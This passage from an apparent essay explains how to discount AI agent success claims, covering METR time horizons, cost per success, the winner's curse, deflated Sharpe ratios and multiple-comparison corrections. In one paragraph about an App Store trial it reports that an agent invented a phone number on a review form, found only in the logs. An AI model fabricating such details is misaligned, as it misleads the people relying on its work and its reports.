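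Developers can also make attempts dependent by changing the setup between them, such as by rewording the prompt, fixing a tool or letting the agent keep notes from its last try. If nineteen failures are followed by a success, the success may be luck from an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, or the first attempt by an agent that now works. The count alone isn't enough to tell which happened, but a few more runs of the final version usually are.

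### Reading METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of agent progress, METR's 50% time horizon, is based on how reliably agents complete tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, has the agent attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Task length here measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

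*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

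This is far better evidence than a demonstration, because METR counts the failures. But a 27-hour horizon means that the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length. For anyone who needs better odds, METR gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's March 2026 analysis put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. If the newest models had the same slope, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes and a 90% horizon of about 40 minutes.

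The actual drop may be less severe. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double a recent model's 80% horizon and cut its 50% horizon by up to 35%. There are also few very long tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

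Selection also affects the human completion times behind the measure, where it makes the agents look worse. METR estimates a task's length from the people who finished it and ignores those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

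It's harder to say how far the horizons apply to work that a computer can't mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Figures from inside OpenAI are lower as well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), a study of agents in the company's own research. It reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

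Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredits the extrapolations people make from METR's chart. He estimated that the best models in September would have a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. But he inferred the 26.7 hours from a different capability index, and METR's own measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success, so part of the gap probably comes from the extrapolation. Some real requests are also unclear or impossible, like one of the tasks Answer.AI gave Devin, and a modest share of these is enough to reduce an 80% horizon to minutes. Naam's point still holds for buyers, because some of their own requests will be unclear or impossible too.

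### When one success is enough

One success also matters when an ability is dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. An agent that breaks into a system on 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting in within 300. Real attempts are not independent, since a well-defended system may resist all 300 and early failures may alert its owner. Still, a defender who waited for a high success rate would act too late. When Kapoor and colleagues got an agent's app into the App Store, they had one success and didn't know the success rate, but they warned Apple four weeks before they told the public. Someone trying to flood the store with spam could tolerate many rejections.

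A low success rate is also tolerable when attempts are cheap and a very reliable checker can pick out the good results. If a checker accepts every good result from the 5% agent but also 5% of the bad ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts all 50 good results and about 48 of the 950 bad ones, so barely half of what it accepts is good. If it accepts only 1% of the bad ones, the good share rises to 84%.

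Apple's review was fairly lax. It approved the agent's app even though the sound switch did nothing and the screenshot had obvious formatting errors. The agent had also invented a phone number for the review form, and the researchers discovered this only when they read the logs.

### Cost per success

A buyer's decision often depends on the average cost of a success. If each attempt costs a, checking its result costs r, and failures do no harm, that average is (a + r)/p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

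Suppose one agent costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while another costs $40 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking is free, the weak agent is the better buy, at $20 per success against about $44. But if checking each result takes $10 worth of a person's time, the weak agent costs $220 per success and the strong one about $56. The weak agent is worse still if failures are harmful, because it fails 19 times for every success. Those failures do no damage if they are programs that fail their tests, but they may do a lot if they are refunds sent to the wrong customers.

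A single run can't establish the cost per success, even if the developer reports the run's cost in full. The App Store trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. Nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A second app could therefore cost much less than the first. But if only one run in four would have succeeded, the cost per success would be about four times the cost of a run. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that, where they can, researchers report successes per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, alongside their best result.

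### Rare successes as early warnings

One good reason not to discount a rare success too heavily is that it may not stay rare. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were originally paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. By then, the best score had doubled about every three months.

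A company that saw an agent complete one of those projects in October 2025 would have been right to assume that the agent would fail at most of the others. It would have been badly wrong if it had planned on the same failure rate for the end of 2026. A single success may be the most useful part of an announcement for judging how good the next agent will be, but it doesn't show which agents will improve. Anthropic's table put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, half the leader's score.

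Some rare successes stay rare for a long time. Kapoor and colleagues cite research showing that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. People can also read too much into a single strong result. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, so her original forecast was fairly close, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

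The way an agent fails is a clue to how soon it will improve. If most attempts end in a crash, a login problem or an exhausted budget after the agent has done the hard part, better scaffolding may fix them within weeks. If the agent usually can't do the hard part, a lone success is a weaker sign that it will soon succeed regularly. The most direct check is to give the same task to successive models, as Carlini did with his compiler. The improvement from one Claude model to the next is better evidence that the ability is becoming routine than his success with Opus 4.6 alone.

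## Discounting the best result of many tries

A developer who has tested ten variants of an agent on the same benchmark will usually publish the highest score. That score is probably too high, even if every test was fair. Anyone who knows roughly how many variants there were, and how much a score varies by chance, can estimate how much too high it is. Investment researchers worked out how to calculate this for backtests.

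### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose all ten variants would solve 50% of an endless supply of similar tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, luck will put some a little above 50% and others a little below. These errors roughly cancel across the ten, but the developer keeps only the variant that scored highest. Its expected score on new tasks is still 50%, so the benchmark result overestimates its ability. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

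The size of the winner's error depends on the number of variants, N, and on the standard deviation of the errors. Bailey and López de Prado use an approximation for the expected highest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Φ⁻¹(x) is the value that a draw falls below with probability x, e is about 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. For ten variants the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57. The exact value is 1.54, so the best of ten equal variants typically scores about one and a half standard deviations too high. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) states that the formula assumes normal errors, independent trials, and an N much larger than 1.

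The expected maximum grows slowly, to 2.5 for 100 variants and 3.2 for 1,000, so an outsider whose guess at N is wrong by a factor of two will get only a slightly different answer.

In finance the usual score is the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of that return. If a strategy has no skill, an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from y years of data has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years. The expected best of 45 such strategies is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, or 2.24 × 0.45 = 1.0. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, therefore warn against trying more than 45 variations on five years of daily prices. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes the reverse calculation, which finds the minimum length of a backtest. Someone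 who tries 1,000 variations needs about ten and a half years of data to bring the best score expected from luck down to 1.0.

Bailey and colleagues also built an online tool that searches randomly generated prices, which contain no real pattern, for the best calendar rule, such as which day of the month to buy on and how long to hold. In their example, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the data used for the search and −0.18 on the data that followed.

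### The deflated Sharpe ratio, term by term

The deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether a strategy did better than the luckiest of N strategies without skill. It starts by setting a bar:

SR0 = √V × E[max]

It then measures how far the observed ratio, SR, lies above the bar:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR0) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − S × SR + (K − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. SR and SR0 are ratios per period, so they are daily ratios if the returns are daily.

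N, the number of trials, affects the calculation only through E[max]. A single preregistered test isn't picked from several trials, so its threshold is zero.

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. If the trials test almost the same strategy, their scores lie close together, and luck can't raise the best score far above the rest. A researcher who doesn't have all the scores can use the variance that chance alone would produce, which is roughly 1/(T − 1).

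T is the number of returns in the record. Because of the square root, a given lead over the bar counts for twice as much on a record four times as long. The returns don't have to be daily; *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, uses one return per purchase.

S is the skewness of the returns, which is negative for a strategy that makes many small gains and an occasional large loss, as an insurer does. K is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make a good record less trustworthy, because the large loss may not have happened yet. For a strategy with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1, the denominator is 1.00 if returns are normal and 1.15 if skewness is −3 and kurtosis is 10, so the same lead equals 13% fewer standard errors in the second case.

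Researchers usually ask for a result of at least 0.95. A result of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio only equaled the bar would have done worse than the observed strategy 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the strategy has skill.

### A bar set by 545 trials

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that read company news could predict share prices well enough to make money. They logged every filter, text encoding, model, baseline and trading strategy they evaluated, and had recorded 545 trials by the time they judged the strategies. The test period had 139 days of returns.

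For N = 545 the expected maximum is 3.08. Most of the logged trials weren't Sharpe ratios, so the researchers used the standard deviation that chance would produce, which is about 1/√138, or 0.085. Multiplying the two gives a bar of 0.26 for the daily Sharpe ratio, or about 4.2 annualized, and few investment funds sustain even half that.

After trading costs, the best of the researchers' main strategies had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.50, or 0.094 a day. The daily figure is 0.168 below the bar, or almost two standard errors after multiplying by √138. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.024. If the researchers had run only this test, the same record would have scored 0.87, which is respectable but still short of 0.95.

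The count of 545 is arguably too high. Many of the trials used data from 2025, and the researchers kept the 2026 test results sealed until they had fixed their plan, so trying many filters on the earlier data couldn't make a strategy lucky on the sealed data. Counting only the ten main strategies for the two principal models lowers the expected maximum to 1.57 and raises the best strategy's result to about 0.32. The conclusion therefore holds with a much smaller N. There were also other reasons to doubt the best strategy, which held one stock on each side on a handful of days.

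An exploratory study later took the log to 1,620 trials. Tripling the count raised the bar only from 0.26 to about 0.29.

### Harvey and Liu's haircut

Investors have long used a cruder discount, halving any backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, call this a serious mistake because the right cut depends on how strong the result was. Their own discount, or "haircut", takes three steps in its simplest form.

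1. Convert the Sharpe ratio into a p-value, the chance that a strategy without skill would do at least this well in a single test.
2. Raise the p-value to allow for N independent tests, using 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the formula for the chance of at least one success in N attempts, with false alarms in place of successes.
3. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have had the new p-value in a single test.

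In their example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which has a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, about 60% lower. Under the same assumptions, a ratio of 1.0 falls only to about 0.7, while a ratio of 0.5 falls almost to zero. Halving all three ratios would therefore be too large a cut for the strongest strategy and far too small for the weakest.

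The calculation depends on a judgment about N. Harvey and Liu point out that researchers had tested at least 316 published factors for explaining share returns, and that thousands more may have gone unreported. Real tests are also correlated, so for practical use Harvey and Liu replace the second step with one of three standard adjustments, which differ in how many false discoveries they allow. The reduced ratio restates the strength of the evidence as if there had been one test, and is not a forecast.

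### Splitting the record thousands of ways

The probability of backtest overfitting measures how well the selection process worked. It is the chance that the strategy that performs best on one part of the data does worse than the median strategy on the rest.

To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, a researcher divides the returns of every strategy tried into the same blocks of time, commonly 16. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16. For each choice, the researcher finds the best strategy on those eight blocks and ranks it against the others on the remaining eight. The estimate is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half on the remaining blocks. If the strategies differ only by luck, the estimate should be around 50%.

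The method makes no assumption about how the returns are distributed. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) also points out that the two halves are always the same size, which makes the comparison fair. But the splits reuse the same 16 blocks, so their results are correlated. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method's inventors for not examining how strongly, and the 12,870 splits certainly provide far less evidence than 12,870 independent tests would.

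A low probability of overfitting can also mislead. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had an AI agent search for trading strategies in US share prices from 2017 to 2021. The best of 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, and the probability of overfitting was 1%. Over the next four years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It still ranked high among the candidates, but most of them were losing money. The deflated Sharpe ratio was a better warning. Its bar was 1.21, and since an annual ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45, the strategy was about 1.1 standard errors above the bar. That gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the 0.95 threshold.

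In another of Gençay's experiments, on a broader set of investments, the probability of overfitting was 80%. Consistent with that, the Sharpe ratio of the agent's chosen strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

The choice of method depends mostly on what data the judge has. Harvey and Liu's haircut suits an outsider, who may have only a published score, the length of the record and a guess at N. The deflated Sharpe ratio is better when the individual returns and the spread of results across trials are available, particularly if the strategy is prone to rare large losses. Splitting the data requires the full record of every candidate, including the rejected ones, so usually only the developer can do it. It is the right choice for checking whether picking the top scorer is a sensible way to choose.

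### How backtests fared later

These corrections rest on assumptions, so it matters how chosen strategies performed afterwards. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading strategies. The strategies came from Quantopian, the company where they worked, whose website let people write and backtest strategies. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later results ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Individual backtest statistics explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in the later ones, and annual returns in the backtests were negatively correlated with later annual returns.

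The later period was under nine months, too short to prove that backtests are worthless. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated over that time has a standard error of about 1.2, enough to hide large differences in skill. The gap between backtest and later performance was also wider for strategies whose creators had run more backtests. This result is more telling, because selection would produce that pattern and a short test period wouldn't.

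Predictors published in academic journals have held up better. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 company characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection, since nobody outside the profession could have traded on most of these findings before publication. Investors who read the papers probably caused much of the remaining fall.

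Researchers still disagree about how many published predictors are real. As Dehkordi and colleagues note, several studies found that many do not replicate or do not survive an adjustment for the number of tests, but Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, concluded that most do replicate. They pooled the evidence from related predictors instead of judging each alone, and checked it against data from 93 countries. A discount that assumes every winner is a fluke would have rejected many real findings.

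Dehkordi and colleagues' own search went worse. In an exploratory study, they tried 75 combinations of model and condition to find where their models' predictions were strongest. Eight passed a strict rule requiring good results in two separate quarters. Before the test period, trading strategies based on these eight had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. In the test period, the results changed sign for five of the eight and were small for the other three.

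So the later fall ranged from about 25% to 100%. Published predictors, which lost least, were usually based on decades of data and had an economic explanation that someone could examine. The combinations that failed came from a broad search through two quarters of data. An agent benchmark resembles that search if a developer has tuned dozens of variants on a few hundred tasks.

### The same discount for a benchmark score

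The method also applies to agents, with tasks in place of returns. If an agent solves half of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and their errors are independent, the best will score about 1.54 × 2.2, or 3.4 points, above its true rate.

The errors usually aren't independent, because every variant is tested on the same 500 tasks. If the benchmark happens to include many tasks that suit the underlying model, all ten variants benefit, so this luck doesn't help one of them beat the others. If the errors have a correlation of r, the part of the error that differs between variants has a standard deviation √(1 − r) times that of the full error. At r = 0.75, this halves the gain to 1.7 points.

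| Equal variants tried | Standard deviations above average | 500 tasks, independent errors | 500 tasks, correlation 0.75 | 100 tasks, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points | 12.5 points |

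These figures assume a 50% success rate, where chance moves scores the most. At 90%, the best of ten independent variants on 500 tasks gains about 2.1 points by chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues' ten identical runs of each agent offer a rough check. An agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so its highest score would normally be about 1.1 to 3.0 points above its average by luck alone.

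Whether a lead is convincing can depend on the correlation. Suppose ten variants average 50% on the 500 tasks and the best scores 56%. If their errors are independent, the best score is 2.6 points, or 1.2 standard errors, above the bar of 53.4%, which gives a deflated score of 0.88. If the correlation is 0.75, the bar falls to 51.7% and chance differences between variants have a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. The best score is then almost four standard deviations above the bar, so the developer can be confident that this variant is better than the average one.

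The terms for skewness and kurtosis hardly matter when each task is passed or failed, because an average over 500 such results is close to normally distributed. They matter more for benchmarks that score an agent by money earned or by how much faster it made a program, because one very high score can account for most of the average.

### What makes agents different

In a backtest, no skill means a Sharpe ratio of zero. Agents have no such natural baseline, because a variant that solves half the tasks clearly has some ability. A judge instead needs the average score of all the variants tried, which developers rarely publish. If the new variants are small changes to the previous version, that version's score can substitute for the average.

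The variants may also differ in true ability, and then subtracting the whole expected maximum discounts the winner too much. Suppose the scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.2. Variances add, so the variance of true ability is 3² − 2.2², or about 4, out of a total of 9. The best estimate of the winner's true lead over the average is then about 4/9 of its observed lead. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the fraction would be about 95%, and the winner would need almost no discount.

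For the same reason, V can mislead when a researcher measures it from the trials themselves. Some terrible candidates can widen the spread of scores, which raises the threshold that good candidates must beat, even though the terrible ones were unlikely to win by luck.

N is usually unknown and easy to undercount. Suppose a results table lists eight variants, but the developer chose them by an automatic search through 10,000 combinations of settings. The threshold is 1.4 standard deviations above average if you count eight trials, but about 3.9 if you count all 10,000.

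The count can also be too large, because many trials are near copies of each other. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier study, measured how closely the strategies in each search moved together and found that a hundred of them behaved like only six to eight independent ones. Ten prompts that differ by a few words are probably just as repetitive. Using the full count is then too strict, although Gençay prefers it because a count reduced for similarity would be easy to exploit.

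Near copies also lower the bar, because they shrink the measured spread, which outweighs the small increase in N. Adding 30 trials that score exactly the average to a log of 30 raises the expected maximum from 2.04 to 2.32 standard deviations but reduces the standard deviation by 30%, so the bar drops by about a fifth. A developer could therefore make a winner look more impressive by testing many mediocre variants alongside it. When Gençay added 30 near copies to real search logs, the bar fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum spread in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the bar could never go down eliminated it.

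Finally, developers usually adjust each variant after seeing how the last one failed, and an agent that improves its own code does this automatically. The fiftieth variant may be better because the developer fixed real faults, in which case the discount is too large. Or the developer may have fitted the agent to the quirks of those 500 tasks, in which case the discount may be too small, because the formula corrects only for luck. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the agent on new tasks, because the original scores could fit either one.

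### Logging every trial

An AI agent can run a hundred experimental trials before a person sees any result. One of Gençay's hundred-candidate searches cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1. But software can count an agent's trials more reliably than researchers can remember their own.

In Gençay's first system, the agent can't write code or run a backtest by itself. It builds each strategy by calling a fixed set of tools, and the same program evaluates every valid strategy and adds a line to a log. N and V for the deflated Sharpe ratio both come from this log, so they don't depend on anyone honestly reporting failed ideas, as long as the agent has no other way to run a test.

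The follow-up applied the correction during the search, so the agent could report a strategy only if it beat a threshold calculated from the agent's own log. Under this rule, the agent reported that nothing qualified in 36 of 37 searches. In 16 searches without the rule, it reported a strategy every time. None of the strategies selected under either rule had later returns clearly above zero. An outsider can recompute every decision from the saved record and check that the results match exactly, which would reveal any entry altered afterwards.

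The experiment didn't include a strategy known to work, so it can't show how often the rule would reject a good one. It could do so often. In the first study, five repeated searches all found strategies that made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, and the rule rejected all of them. Holding the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years, so the strategies weren't remarkable, but a true ratio of 0.6 takes about 11 years of data to distinguish from zero. An agent developer has an easier problem, because adding tasks to a benchmark is quicker than waiting for more years of prices.

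A similar log for a coding agent would record each variant, the tasks it ran on and its score, and would include crashed and abandoned runs. Gençay suggests judging such an agent on tests it has never seen, taking into account how many candidate fixes it scored on the visible tests. He hasn't tried the method outside finance.

### What the log misses

A complete log of tries doesn't show whether the individual results are sound. Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum.

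People and agents can also learn from data without running a trial. Dehkordi and colleagues disclose that their AI research assistant had seen some test-period statistics before they designed their exploratory study, and that this shaped the design. They were far more careful than most, having sealed the data behind a software lock, frozen their plan and logged each access. A developer who reads an agent's benchmark failures and then rewrites its prompt has done something similar, but the log would show only one new variant.

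In systems with several agents, the leak can be part of the design. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a group of agents that search for trading signals while others evaluate them. The evaluators can read results from the test period when they give advice, so information from the test gets back into the search. Li and colleagues therefore keep a further period that no agent may access, and treat only that one as fully isolated. Their system also stores each message between agents in replayable form, which would help an auditor trace such a leak.

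Some trials took place before the log began. A language model asked for a trading strategy tends to suggest ideas such as buying recent winners, which people have tested for decades and written about because they worked, so even its first suggestion is the result of earlier selection. Likewise, a developer who starts with a popular open-source scaffold benefits from the variants that other people tried and dropped, often on the same benchmark.

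A log can also be too narrow, covering only one of many searches. Gençay ran 37 searches of about a hundred trials each, more than 3,000 in total, and set the passing threshold for each search from that search's trials alone. Only one strategy passed. Gençay takes this as a sign that the rule can accept strong results as well as reject weak ones, but one pass in 37 is also about what luck might produce. The strategy's later Sharpe ratio was 0.58, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. If a company published only that search, with a complete and accurate log, a reader would discount the result for about a hundred trials when the real number was over thirty times as large.

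## Allowing for chosen benchmarks and many comparisons

A developer can test one version of an agent once on each of twenty benchmarks and announce only those where it came first. Each announced score may be fair, but a claim that the agent is "best on these benchmarks" or "beats experts on these tasks" also depends on the results the developer left out.

### False wins among twenty comparisons

Suppose an agent is exactly as good as its rival on all 20 benchmarks, and the developer tests each difference at the 5% level. The agent then has a 5% chance of a false win on each benchmark. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), by the same calculation as for the earlier agent that succeeded 5% of the time. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the same figure for 20 such tests. Even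 with five comparisons, the chance is 23%.

Many published tests are two-sided, so they split the 5% between false wins and false losses. The chance of at least one false win in 20 comparisons is then 40%, which is still far too high for a developer to rely on a single win.

### Three corrections applied to ten results

The table shows hypothetical results for an agent that a developer compared with human experts on ten office tasks. Each p-value is the chance of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the agent and the experts were equally good. The other columns give the highest p-value that counts as a win under each correction, starting from a 5% significance level.

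| Rank | Task | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching invoices | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Repairing spreadsheets | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Translating manuals | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Writing software tests | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Summarising contracts | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
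| 6 | Drafting job adverts | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Checking expenses | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Planning travel | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Editing video | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Negotiating prices | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| | Wins | 8 without correction | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Bonferroni's method divides 5% by the number of comparisons and applies the resulting limit, here 0.005, to every task. This keeps the chance of even one false win at 5% or less. Only the first two p-values are low enough.

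Holm's method gives the same guarantee and accepts every win that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more. It starts by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If that result passes, nine comparisons remain, so the next limit is 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on. The method stops at the first failure, which here is the fourth task, because its p-value of 0.012 is above 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. Bonferroni's main advantage is therefore that an outsider can use it with one p-value and a count of the comparisons.

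The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted wins that are false. It multiplies 0.005 by each result's rank to set a limit, then works up the list from the largest p-value until one is within its limit. Here that is rank 7, where 0.034 is below 0.035, so the method accepts that result and the six with smaller p-values. Contract summaries therefore count as a win even though their p-value of 0.026 is slightly above its own limit. The limit at rank 7 is 0.035 because, if no lead were real, ten comparisons with that cut-off would produce 0.35 false wins on average, which is 5% of seven.

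This version works if the comparisons are independent or positively correlated. Harvey and Liu prefer a stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, that works with any kind of dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, and would accept only the invoice result.

The right method depends on how much harm a false win would do. Harvey and Liu think that guarding against even one error suits a space mission, where a single faulty part can be catastrophic, but that an asset manager can accept some false discoveries among many. Similarly, a company that plans to let the agent work unsupervised on every task it "won" should use Holm's method. If the company only wants a shortlist of tasks for a trial, Benjamini-Hochberg is better, because the trial will probably expose a false win, but nobody will try a task that was wrongly left off the list.

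A claim that an agent beats experts on all ten tasks needs no correction, because every p-value would have to be below 0.05. The agent in the table does not meet that threshold on video editing or price negotiation.

### Should the bar be a t-statistic of 3?

A t-statistic is a measured effect divided by its standard error. Researchers have traditionally accepted a result when its t-statistic is above about 2, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *... and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that this threshold was much too low for new factors proposed to explain share returns, because so many people had searched the same data. They estimated that 71% of the factors researchers had tried were missing from the record. After allowing for these, they calculated a minimum t-statistic of 3.18 with the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, or about 4.0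 with Bonferroni's. They would accept a somewhat lower threshold for a factor derived from theory than for one found by searching, though never as low as 2.

A t-statistic of 3 is roughly the Bonferroni threshold for 20 two-sided comparisons between agents at the 5% level. If two agents each solve about half of 500 tasks and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. A t-statistic of 2 then requires a lead of about 6 points, and a t-statistic of 3 requires 9.5.

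The higher bar also rejects real leads. An agent whose true lead is two standard errors has about a 52% chance of passing the usual test but only a 16% chance of reaching three standard errors. Whether the higher bar is worthwhile depends on how many of the tested differences are real. The economist Andrew Chen gives an example in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2018). If researchers test 1,000 worthless factors, about 50 pass the usual bar, and every discovery is false. If they also test 1,000 real factors and 950 of those pass, the same 50 errors make up only 5% of the discoveries, and there is no need for a higher bar.

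Chen found that the published record can't show which case applies, because the failures that would settle it are mostly unpublished. His estimates of the share of worthless factors ranged from 0 to 70%, and the bar needed for a 5% false discovery rate ranged from 0 to 3.0. The published predictors are easier to assess. In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2018), Chen and Zimmermann estimated that correcting for publication bias reduced the predictors' returns by only 12%. They warn in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) that this result may not hold in other fields, and that the bias seems much larger in forecasts of the whole stock market.

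Both of Chen's cases occur with agents. When a developer compares a new generation of models with one from a year earlier, most of the leads are probably real, and a bar of 3 would reject many of them. That bar is sensible when the developer compares ten wordings of a prompt, because most of those differences are probably due to luck.

### Partial pooling

Instead of accepting or rejecting each lead, a judge can move all of them towards their average, and move the noisiest ones furthest. This is partial pooling, which Gelman and colleagues recommend over the usual corrections. For leads measured on several benchmarks, the formula is

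pooled lead = average lead + w × (measured lead − average lead)

where w = V_true / (V_true + V_noise). V_true is the variance of the true leads between benchmarks, and V_noise is the variance that chance adds to each measurement.

Suppose an agent leads its rival by an average of 2 points across ten benchmarks, and by 11 points on the one in the headline. If the standard deviation is 3 points for chance and 2 points for the true leads, w is 4/13 and the headline lead shrinks to 4.8 points. The judge can estimate V_true as in the earlier correction for a winning variant.

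Gelman and colleagues tested partial pooling in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the real differences between schools were small compared with the noise. Without correction, at least one difference between schools was significant in 47% of the simulations, and the significant differences were in the right direction only 63% of the time. With partial pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%.

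Partial pooling can also support more confident claims than a false-discovery correction, as it did when the same researchers compared school mathematics scores across US states, where the real differences were large.

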